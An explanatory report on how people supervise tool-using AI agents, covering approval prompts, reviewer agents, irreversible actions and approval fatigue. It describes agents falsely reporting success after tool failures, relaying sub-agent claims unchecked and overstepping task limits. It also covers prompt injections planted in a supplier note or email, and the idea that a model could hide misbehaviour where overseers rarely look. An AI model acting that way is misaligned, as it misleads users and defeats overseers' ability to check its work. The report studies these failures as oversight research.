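# Human oversight and usability of deployed AI agents that use tools

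## How tool-using agents act and how people supervise them

An AI agent is a system that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, choosing each step based on the results of the last. The tools are ordinary programs and services, such as a mailbox, a web browser, a command line or a payment form. A language model picks the tools and supplies their inputs, so one sentence from a user can lead to dozens of searches, clicks, edits and messages. Oversight means watching what an agent does and being able to correct, stop or reverse it in time. The overseer is very often the person who gave the agent the task.

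Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In autumn 2026 agents reached a much wider public. In September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that shops, fills in forms and sends email. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though some may not use Muse regularly. Later in September OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan and to users in Europe on December 2. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that its agent needs no technical experience, so many of the people now supervising agents presumably have none.

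### The agent loop

A chatbot answers with text, which changes nothing outside the conversation until the reader acts on it. Johann Laux, who leads a project on the law of human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, considers that reader a human "in the loop" because they decide whether to use the text. An agent can act on its own recommendation, so Laux considers the person overseeing it "on the loop", supervising a process that goes ahead without them.

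An agent works in a simple loop. The software around the model sends it the user's goal, descriptions of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to one outside program with the inputs filled in. The software runs the call and adds the result, such as a list of emails, a web page or an error, to the record. The model then processes the longer record and returns another message or tool call. The loop continues until the model returns a final message or a question for the user, or the user interrupts. Anthropic cites a shorter description by the programmer Simon Willison, who says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

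The model only requests actions, and other software executes them, so a person or a second program can refuse an action before it runs. Approval prompts pause the agent at this point until someone allows or refuses the action.

The user specifies a result, and the agent decides how to achieve it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes this as delegating discretion as well as action. It calls the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Errors can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan, and again when the agent carries out the plan on real websites and files.

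### An example: the duplicate hotel booking

Suppose a traveller has booked the same hotel twice for the same weekend and tells an agent to cancel the duplicate. The agent searches the traveller's mail, opens the booking site, infers which booking the traveller means, submits the cancellation and emails the hotel to confirm.

| Step | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mail | The agent finds two confirmations | Only reads |
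| Open the booking site | The agent loads both reservations in the traveller's account | Only reads |
| Infer which booking is meant | The model settles on one of the two, without any tool call | Changes nothing outside, but determines what the later steps do |
| Submit the cancellation | The booking site releases the room | Changes something; rebooking depends on a free room and the current price |
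| Email the hotel | A message goes out in the traveller's name | Changes something; cannot be undone |

The most likely serious mistake here is choosing the wrong booking to cancel. The agent might take the newer reservation for an accidental duplicate when the traveller made it on purpose to get a second bed. The agent makes this choice in the one step that involves no tool call, so no approval prompt appears. The mistake becomes visible, if at all, in the cancellation request that follows.

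Products sort actions roughly as the table does. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* separates reading from making changes, and lists sending an email and deleting a record among the actions that may need additional review. Some of the sorting depends on labels that come with the tools. The blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared standard for connecting models to tools, describes four of them: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. An application can skip the prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. The standard treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive.

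These labels are hints written by the tool's supplier, and a dishonest supplier can label a tool read-only when it deletes files. An honest supplier could fairly mark an email tool non-destructive because it only adds a message, even though nobody can take the email back. A label also applies to the tool rather than to each call, so it is the same whether the agent cancels the right booking or the wrong one.

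### Ways to supervise an agent

How much supervision an agent gets depends partly on its design. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy even when its capabilities and surroundings stay the same. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Actual products combine several methods of supervision and let the user switch between them.

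The most direct way to supervise an agent is to approve each action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a "Manually approve" mode for its browser agent, in which Claude pauses before every action and the user allows or denies it. ChatGPT has four settings for connected apps: ask about everything, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or (for some apps) allow everything. With reading allowed, the traveller would see no prompts during the mail search but would expect one before the agent sent the email. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, although Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found a default setting that prompts for only some actions.

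Approving each action requires the person to be available whenever the agent pauses and to judge each request on its merits. To approve the cancellation, the traveller has to match a reservation number in a prompt to a booking they half remember. Long tasks produce many prompts, and people pay less attention as they answer them, which is known as approval fatigue. Products therefore offer standing permissions, which let the agent take a class of actions without asking again. In Claude in Chrome, a standing permission can cover a whole website. Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization, and some actions, including purchases, remain off limits. Cancelling a reservation is in neither group, so a traveller who clicked "always allow" while the agent was only looking at the booking site may have approved the cancellation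 as well.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. In the older version of Claude in Chrome's side panel, Claude drafts a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works independently within those limits, except for a few sensitive actions. The user therefore has to foresee what could go wrong before the agent has found anything out. In the hotel task, the traveller would reasonably approve the plan "Find the duplicate booking and cancel it", but could not tell from it which booking the agent would cancel. A plan drafted after the mail search could identify the booking. The newer side panel has no plan step. In manual mode, Claude may ask a clarifying question or two and then requests approval for each action.

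A person can also let the agent run, watch, and interrupt when something looks wrong. They follow the action trace, the record of steps that the product shows as text, screenshots or summaries. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to follow progress in the conversation, to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information, and to take over the browser themselves if necessary. Users have to watch continuously and spot mistakes quickly, because the agent may click "cancel" very soon after choosing a booking. This also fits poorly with how companies sell these products. The cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer, and Engadget describes the appeal of Muse and Dots as no longer having to check on a task every five minutes. OpenAI combines the two approaches by letting the agent run unwatched but having it ask for confirmation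 before steps that are hard to reverse, such as confirming a booking or making a payment.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards fits more easily into a working day. Muse keeps what Meta calls a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do. But the reviewer must be able to reconstruct what happened from the record, which can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words.

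Checking only an agent's result is quicker than checking its procedure, but it can mislead. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to average the movement of a group of fruit flies. The agent used data from one fly instead, and by chance the numbers were close enough to the true average to seem right. The researchers noticed the error only when they reviewed the procedure. They could discard the analysis and run it again, but a traveller who reads the audit trail that evening and finds that an agent gave up the wrong room may be too late to get it back.

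In some products, a model reviews the agent's proposed actions in place of a person. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this option in Codex, its coding agent. Approval requests go to the user by default, but a setting sends eligible ones to a reviewer agent instead. The reviewer looks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, weaken security or take destructive actions. It refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids them. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. Muse's comparable component, the Sentinel, must approve everything the agent sends to the internet and asks the user when needed. In the newer Claude in Chrome panel, automatic review is the default.

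An automatic reviewer removes most of the prompts, but the person has to decide in advance how far to trust it and still has to handle the cases it passes back. Anthropic advises users to monitor the work closely, or return to manual approval, when money, messages in their name or important files are at stake. One reason is that a reviewer may miss mistakes like the one in the hotel task. Cancelling the wrong reservation on the right website leaks no data and steals no passwords, and the traveller did ask for a cancellation. A reviewer that has only the same two emails can probably tell no better than the agent which booking the traveller meant.

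The remaining method is to limit in advance what the agent can access. In Codex, a sandbox (an isolated environment) determines what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask. On a user's own computer, the default sandbox has no network access and lets Codex edit files and run commands without asking, but only within the current project. This suits programming because most of its effects stay in one folder. A hotel cancellation takes effect on somebody else's computer, so a sandbox that blocked it would block the task itself. The traveller can still narrow the agent's access by letting Muse read mail but not send it, which prevents it from sending the email to the hotel.

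Limits set in advance need no attention while the agent works, but the user has to know which settings exist and anticipate which ones will matter. Passi and Singh use the term "steering" for both these limits and instructions given in advance. They point out that an agent with too few instructions has to guess, but writing too many means the user does much of the work the agent was there to do. In this case, one extra sentence, "keep the one with two beds", would have been enough if the traveller had thought of it.

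### What effective oversight requires

Each of these methods gives a person some formal opportunity to step in, but the person may not be able to use it. Passi and Singh divide the ability to use it into four components. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail. Observation is the ability to see and interpret the agent's actions, including its intermediate steps and assumptions. Control is the ability to direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or requiring confirmation for certain actions. Timely intervention means pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

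For the traveller, knowledge includes knowing that the agent may guess what an ambiguous request means. Observation would mean seeing both reservations side by side with the agent's choice marked, not just a message that a cancellation is in progress. A rule that the agent can't cancel a reservation without confirmation would provide control. The traveller has to intervene before the agent submits the form.

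Intervention depends on the other three components, but in the agent systems Passi and Singh have observed, builders mostly provide intervention and sometimes control, and neglect knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to the fact that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Market incentives also contribute, by rewarding products that finish tasks smoothly over products whose work is easy to inspect.

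The support for this framework is qualitative and comes from interviews, earlier research and fieldwork in the fruit-fly laboratory, where specialists ran agents on repeatable test tasks and then examined the results. Passi and Singh do not measure how often ordinary users lack each component, and a household user of Muse works under quite different conditions from a biologist with a benchmark. Still, the dependence they describe is hard to dispute in the hotel case. ChatGPT's cloud browser lets the traveller stop a task at any time, but a traveller who does not know that the agent has picked the wrong booking has no reason to stop it.

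## Why actions taken through tools are hard to supervise

Researchers described much of this difficulty before agents reached the general public. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a problem of common ground, a term from the psychology of conversation for the knowledge and assumptions that two parties share. Someone who asks a colleague to cancel a hotel room builds common ground through questions and corrections. The user of an agent has to convey a goal and some preferences, and needs to learn what the agent can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what else it has changed and whether it reached the goal.

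Bansal and colleagues list twelve such challenges. They attribute the new difficulty to models that accept open-ended requests in ordinary language, and to tools that let those models change accounts and files. The paper reports no experiment and most of its examples are invented, so it shows what could go wrong but not how often. Later work has developed several of these challenges into separate arguments and tested a few of them. Some of the arguments apply to any AI output, and others only to agents that take actions.

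### Permissions cover single steps, but harm appears in the outcome

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), an essay in Tech Policy Press, distinguishes three levels: task, operation and outcome. Users authorise a task in words, and products set permissions for single operations, such as running a command or opening a file. Harm appears in the outcome, which no one specifically approved. Huang writes that a record of approvals might show "forty-seven green lights" without showing what outcome they lead to.

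Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a duplicate hotel reservation, and the booking site times out just after the agent cancels the newer one. The agent reloads the account, finds one reservation, mistakes it for the duplicate and asks to cancel it. Each approval prompt looks reasonable on its own because the traveller asked for a cancellation, but approving both leaves the traveller without a room.

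*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes cumulative authorization failures, which are violations that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows that tool and that recipient, the file name is unremarkable, and the approval prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

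They also ran a test in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's stated limits. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, or 55%. That figure includes both cumulative violations and simpler ones, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. In a separate test of cumulative violations alone, an automatic monitor detected 69 of 80 when it tracked the effects of earlier steps and 16 of 80 when it did not.

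Checking actions one at a time cannot enforce one kind of rule, however good the checker is. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy slots influence what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers a certain free time. In a second run, the only change is that the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers a different free time. Both offers are acceptable, and only comparing them reveals that the reason affected the choice. Any single run is consistent with the rule, so a monitor that looks at one run at a time cannot flag a violation without also flagging compliant runs.

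Pandey and colleagues had nine language models review such runs step by step. Eight never objected in 30 trials each, and the ninth objected in three. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the problem every time. Models also differed in how often they made this sort of mistake when acting as agents. In a simpler calendar task, where each disclosure was allowed but the total exceeded what the user had agreed to, one model went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs and another never did. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every failure. The hotel case is similarly simple, because a program that counted the remaining reservations could have stopped the second cancellation.

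With standing permissions, an approval given once can let actions run without review weeks or months later. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measures the share of actions that would need approval in a fresh installation but run without an approval request after a history of harmless tasks. That share grew quickly in systems that reuse approvals broadly and more slowly in those that reuse them only for closely matching actions.

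None of this is unique to AI. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that computer security research established long ago that a system built from secure parts may not be secure. A chatbot's answer can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. But the reader has the complete answer before acting on it, whereas an agent's first steps take effect before the last one has been chosen.

Huang suggests a demanding test, drawn from Google DeepMind's framework *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). If nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the user has granted a licence rather than delegated a task. "Cancel the duplicate" would pass if the traveller added that exactly one reservation, with two beds, must remain. "Plan a nice weekend" would fail because it has no such specification. Huang accepts that most everyday use of agents is licensing by this standard. Better prompts do not settle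 who is then responsible for the result.

### Some actions have no undo

Permission to use a tool does not guarantee that anyone can reverse a mistake made with it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed state.

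The hotel cancellation meets the first condition because the confirmation email records the booking. It fails the second because only the hotel can give the room back, and it fails the third as soon as another guest takes the room. Booking a different room would only compensate for the cancellation, and it might cost more. The email to the hotel fails the third condition once someone reads it, and deleting the sent copy doesn't change that.

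Undoing an agent's action can also cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's change. Similarly, if the traveller's partner noticed the missing room and booked a replacement, and the traveller then persuaded the hotel to reinstate the original, they would have a duplicate booking again.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 suppliers and projects by the severity of their actions. They placed 203 above the lowest class, which covers reading, and 115 of those in the most severe class, which includes anything delivered to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and nearly all the others were more severe. The true proportion of tools in the higher classes is therefore uncertain, and even an exact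 figure would not show how often agents use them.

For actions like these, a review afterwards comes too late. Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents ask permission before any costly or irreversible step. In their example, an agent frees up storage by deleting old files, including project documents the user had meant to check first. Following this recommendation requires identifying irreversible steps in advance, which depends as much on the circumstances as on the type of action. For example, cancelling a hotel room is much more serious when the town is full than when the hotel is half empty, because the user may not be able to find another room.

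Text can also have irreversible effects. A reader cannot forget a confidential detail, and a patient may act on bad medical advice, although in the medical case a person decides whether to act. Some actions taken through tools are reversible. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can usually reverse an agent's edits, which helps explain why reviewing afterwards works better for code than for travel. But Waghmare and Sufi found a case where the documented way to undo a saved change did not fully restore a project that was in the middle of merging two versions.

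### Effects reach systems the overseer cannot see

An agent asked to book a flight might also sign the user up for a credit card to get a discount, while the user sees only a cheap ticket. Bansal and colleagues use this example to show that an agent can achieve the goal and still change something the user would want to know about.

In the hotel task, the cancellation might also release a parking space attached to the booking, or trigger a partial refund to an old card. The hotel, the bank and the booking site each have information about part of the result. The agent's record contains only what its tools returned, perhaps just "cancellation successful", so a traveller who reads all of it would not learn that the parking space was released.

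Permissions can be just as fragmented. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode worked through a remote browser, and they found no way to set permissions for it. The agent opened Gmail freely in this browser, although ChatGPT needed permission to reach Gmail through its ordinary connection. A user who had restricted that connection could reasonably have believed the mailbox was protected. In the Claude chatbot, they chose the setting "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. They conclude that such designs appear to give users control while reducing the control they have. They tested from the outside, and the products change often, so these behaviours may no longer occur.

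Missing records also hamper automatic supervision. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor only part of the agent's activity, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69.

This argument depends on tool use more than the others do, because a model that only produces text can't act on other systems. Older software also acts across systems, as when a payroll program pays staff and reports to the tax office, but its designers decided in advance which systems it would use. An agent decides this as it works, so its overseer may not know which systems to check.

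### Tool results can mislead both the agent and the overseer

A model receives a tool's result only as text that other code has prepared. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) deals with errors in this code, which can leave out that a list was cut short or present an estimate as if it came from a record. Suppose the traveller's mail search returns the ten latest matches without mentioning that there are more. The eleventh is a message from a friend who is coming along and needs a bed. Without it, the agent concludes that the second reservation was an accident. A traveller who checks the search results in the action trace sees the same ten emails and may well agree.

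The agent can also misreport a result it received correctly. If the booking site returned an error and the agent reported a successful cancellation, the traveller would find out only when the bill arrived. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested what six models reported after a tool had failed, and found false claims of success in 22.8% of responses under the baseline instructions. That average depends heavily on the mix of prompts. In the three models tested first, the rate reached 85% when the prompt forced a choice between set answers and was near zero when the prompt was neutral. Developers treat the problem as real. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores its models for false completion claims, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work.

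Outsiders can also exploit tool results, because these reach the model as text, just as the user's instructions do. Michael and Roesner describe agents as unavoidably conflating instructions and data. Anyone who can email the traveller can therefore try to direct the agent, for instance by writing that the older booking is invalid and should be cancelled. The supplier's note in the invoice example works the same way.

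Chatbots also make false statements and repeat bad sources, but when an agent uses tools, a false result can lead directly to another action, and text from a stranger can trigger one. In one respect, tools make checking easier. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* points out that a false claim about completed work contradicts the agent's own tool records, so a checker can expose it without outside knowledge. This helps only when the records are correct.

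### Agents fill in what the user left out

Users leave out details that are obvious or that they haven't thought of. *AM-Bench* (Kaiyu Huang, Yiting Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when instructions have such gaps. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four agent programs, produced 20,160 runs.

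| Version of the task | Runs that completed the task | Runs that respected the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When instructions omit a constraint, agents still complete the task just as often, so the user receives a finished task and has little reason to look further. A missing goal is easier to notice because it usually stops the work. The 4.7% shows how seldom agents correctly guessed limits that their instructions had omitted, in environments stocked with tools that would break those limits. It does not measure how often agents disobey limits they have been given.

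Agents could have asked about the missing constraints but usually didn't. In three of the four programs, they requested clarification in about a tenth of the incomplete tasks, and in the fourth, in about a quarter. Huang and colleagues estimate that if users had answered these questions, compliance with the missing constraints would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%. An agent has no obvious reason to ask about a constraint that nothing in the task suggests, such as the traveller's wish for a second bed, unless it finds the friend's email.

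The pattern extends to more consequential work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions for running software systems and found that various agents and models consistently overstepped the task's boundaries.

All language models guess. When Bansal and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot for papers citing an earlier paper, it returned links to the earlier paper itself. A user can ignore that answer and ask again, but the effects of a guess made through a tool can remain after the user corrects it. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wants to add a company's shares to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent assumes Apple and adds it. When the user specifies Zeta Corp, the agent adds that too but leaves Apple on the list. The paper calls this contamination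 irreversible, which seems too strong, since the user could delete the entry in seconds after noticing it, though noticing the mistake might not be enough in the case of the hotel room.

### Handing work to other agents hides who asked for what

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how information is lost when one agent uses another as a tool. The first agent summarises the user's task and gives the second agent part of the description. The second agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on, but not the user.

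Suppose the traveller did write "keep the one with two beds". Their personal agent passes the job to a travel agent program as "cancel the duplicate reservation this weekend". The program cancels the room with two beds, and the hotel's system records a valid request from the travel company. Each party can show that it followed the instructions it received. The report that comes back may also be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that Anthropic has acknowledged its Claude Opus 5 model can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

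*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long delegation chains and doubts that a user can reasonably audit agents several steps away. It proposes fixed points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user to renew its authority.

Information can be lost or garbled when one agent hands a task to another, as it can in human organisations, even if the agents only exchange text. When agents use tools, a handover can also pass on permissions. For example, a helper that only has to summarise a page might inherit permission to submit forms on it. The evidence on this point is still mostly conceptual. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the proposed remedies, such as narrowing permissions at each handover, as a design intuition shared by a few early sources.

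### Would fuller traces solve the problem?

Several of these arguments concern missing information, which products could address by displaying every step, the agent's current plan and its reasons for each choice. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues partly supports this approach. It tested the conventional prompt and three other interfaces that gave reviewers progressively more help. The last two interfaces contained the same facts.

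| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

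Reviewers who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests. But those shown every relevant fact still approved about a third of the unsafe requests, and took more than twice as long as those shown the short description. Arranging the facts around their effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but with 20 people per interface the difference could be due to chance. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30. Half of all the requests were unsafe, which gave reviewers good reason to stay alert, so people who see an unsafe request once a month would probably do worse.

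Passi and Singh argue that current forms of agent transparency do not give people knowledge they can use. They point out that logs are long and that the relevant records are scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory. Live displays of the agent's plan tend to show what the system can easily produce, which may not be what the user needs to notice, and the plan can change while the user is reading it. They also argue that the model's own account of its reasoning cannot replace an audit, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

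Fieldwork in a fruit-fly laboratory includes a case where a person can see an agent's work and still miss an error. One task was to label when a fly's leg is on the ground. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

Passi and Singh therefore call for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning a few cues that reveal a problem while there is still time to act. The lead researcher in the laboratory used such a cue when he plotted the positions of a left and a right leg, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. The plot is quick to check, but only for someone who knows how flies walk, and it misses the one-frame shift. For the traveller, a comparable cue would be the number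 of beds in each reservation, but a designer would have to foresee that beds matter, among dozens of other details. Highlighting every detail brings back the original difficulty. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a social media agent that sends so many updates that its user overlooks the one about a badly timed post.

This argument persuasively counters the idea that more records are enough. It doesn't show that better displays would fail, and Passi and Singh don't think they would. Software could summarise the consequences of an action, as in the last interface in the table, but the reviewer would then depend on the summary being right. Hossain and colleagues recognise this problem. Their experiment did not test whether people notice when a summary is wrong, but they suggest doing so.

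No display can solve all of these problems. A trace cannot unsend an email, and it cannot include a search result that the tool never returned or a reason that the traveller never wrote down.

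## How much review a person can do well

Fuller records and clearer prompts help only if someone reads them attentively. Psychologists studied how well people supervise machines long before language models existed, mostly in control rooms, cockpits and laboratory simulations. Two papers from 2026 extend this work to agents. One argues that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. The other models a reviewer who gets tired, and finds that asking for fewer approvals can be safer.

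### Lessons from control rooms and cockpits

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants under computer control, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers had automated whatever they could specify and left the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. A once-experienced plant operator who has mostly been watching may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target, just when a fault calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly has little information to act on. The same is true of a traveller who gets an agent's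 approval prompt in the middle of dinner.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950, which suggested that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also often install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

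That fairly describes a programmer checking code that an agent writes faster than anyone can read. It fits the traveller with two hotel bookings less well. The agent reads confirmation emails faster, but only the traveller knows that a friend needs the second bed. Users still know better than the agent what they meant, but they can only use that knowledge if they notice that the agent is making the decision for them.

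A person can also usually pause an agent safely, unlike an aircraft. An approval prompt removes the time pressure, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. A user who lets the agent run and tries to catch mistakes as they happen loses this advantage.

Later researchers studied what operators lose when they stop doing the work themselves. Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing now, why, and what it will do next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They thought awareness most likely fell because people had shifted from working through information to passively receiving it. The amount of control people kept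 also mattered. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several ways of dividing a control task between person and computer, since intermediate arrangements might keep operators involved. Endsley's review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of what a system is doing, and less able to take over, as it becomes more autonomous and reliable.

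Reliability also affects how much people check. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Companies sell personal agents so that people can do other things while the agent works, which creates this condition.

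The people in these control rooms and cockpits had training and knew one system well. Most users of a personal agent have neither advantage, so the limits on attention probably apply to them at least as strongly. The findings about lost skill are harder to apply to these users, because many everyday tasks need little skill to check.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Approval fatigue differs from the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. An operator in a quiet control room has almost nothing to look at, while the user of a busy agent may have to answer dozens of requests. In both cases, dangerous events are rare and people get little reward for looking closely.

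Parasuraman and Riley explain that rare dangers produce many false alarms because designers often choose an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them harmful, and a guard flags the harmful one along with 5% of the others. The user receives about 51 prompts, all but one of them false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley also found that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, which they call "disuse". A user who neglects approval prompts may click "allow" without reading them, and so both ignores the warning and trusts the agent too much.

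The term "fatigue" covers at least two processes. People get tired, and rest should help with that. They also learn from experience that the prompts are nearly always harmless, and rest doesn't change that expectation, which is usually correct. A high approval rate is not enough to tell either process from careful review. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its permission prompts, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless.

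### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Samir Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*.

One argument is that users of agents are overloaded. They pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and trying to foresee side effects, all from long and scattered records. Under this load, people tend to rely on quick, habitual judgement, which psychologists call System 1, when review requires the slower, more deliberate System 2. People do not switch easily between the two mid-task. They are also more likely to agree with a proposal if they see it before forming their own view, an effect known as anchoring.

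People who delegate a task get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn it well enough to recognise a bad result. Experts can also miss bad results, especially just outside their specialty, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

The third step is a feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and many evaluate deployed agents by how often they complete tasks or how often users object. Suppose an agent can either show the traveller both bookings and point out that they differ, or write "Cancelling your duplicate booking as requested". A tired user probably approves the second version more readily. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which encourage still less scrutiny, even if no one intends this. Mitchell and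 colleagues also warn that a model could deliberately confine its misbehaviour to what it predicts the overseer is unlikely to inspect.

They call the loop "potential", which seems right. They support one link by citing research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them. But a company that measures approvals does not necessarily train on them, and the paper gives no case in which an agent learned to exploit tired users. They also propose checking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, which would help test the idea.

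Little of the other evidence comes from agents either. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on two studies of software engineers who work with coding agents, and on personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment. The rest of their evidence on people comes from doctors using AI in colonoscopies, essay writers, students using chatbots, people operating several drones at once, and older automation. For instance, they cite signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from deciding whether an agent may delete a file.

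Much of this research is also about people using AI to do work rather than supervising it. A doctor who relies on AI to spot abnormalities gets less practice at spotting them. The traveller loses no comparable skill by approving cancellations, because choosing the right booking mostly requires knowing who is coming along. The argument that oversight overloads people in the short term is fairly strong, since it depends on general limits of attention. The claim that oversight causes a lasting decline in skill is plausible for specialised work such as programming, but is still largely an extrapolation.

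### Objections and replies

People may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. They also point to accounts from people who struggle to stay attentive, and argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. They cite a study in which training models to reason better made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

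These replies show that the new task is harder and that some people find it difficult now. But people can learn difficult tasks, and the study of tool errors tested models, not their overseers. Researchers would have to follow the same overseers over months to settle the matter. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on how people's abilities change in different settings.

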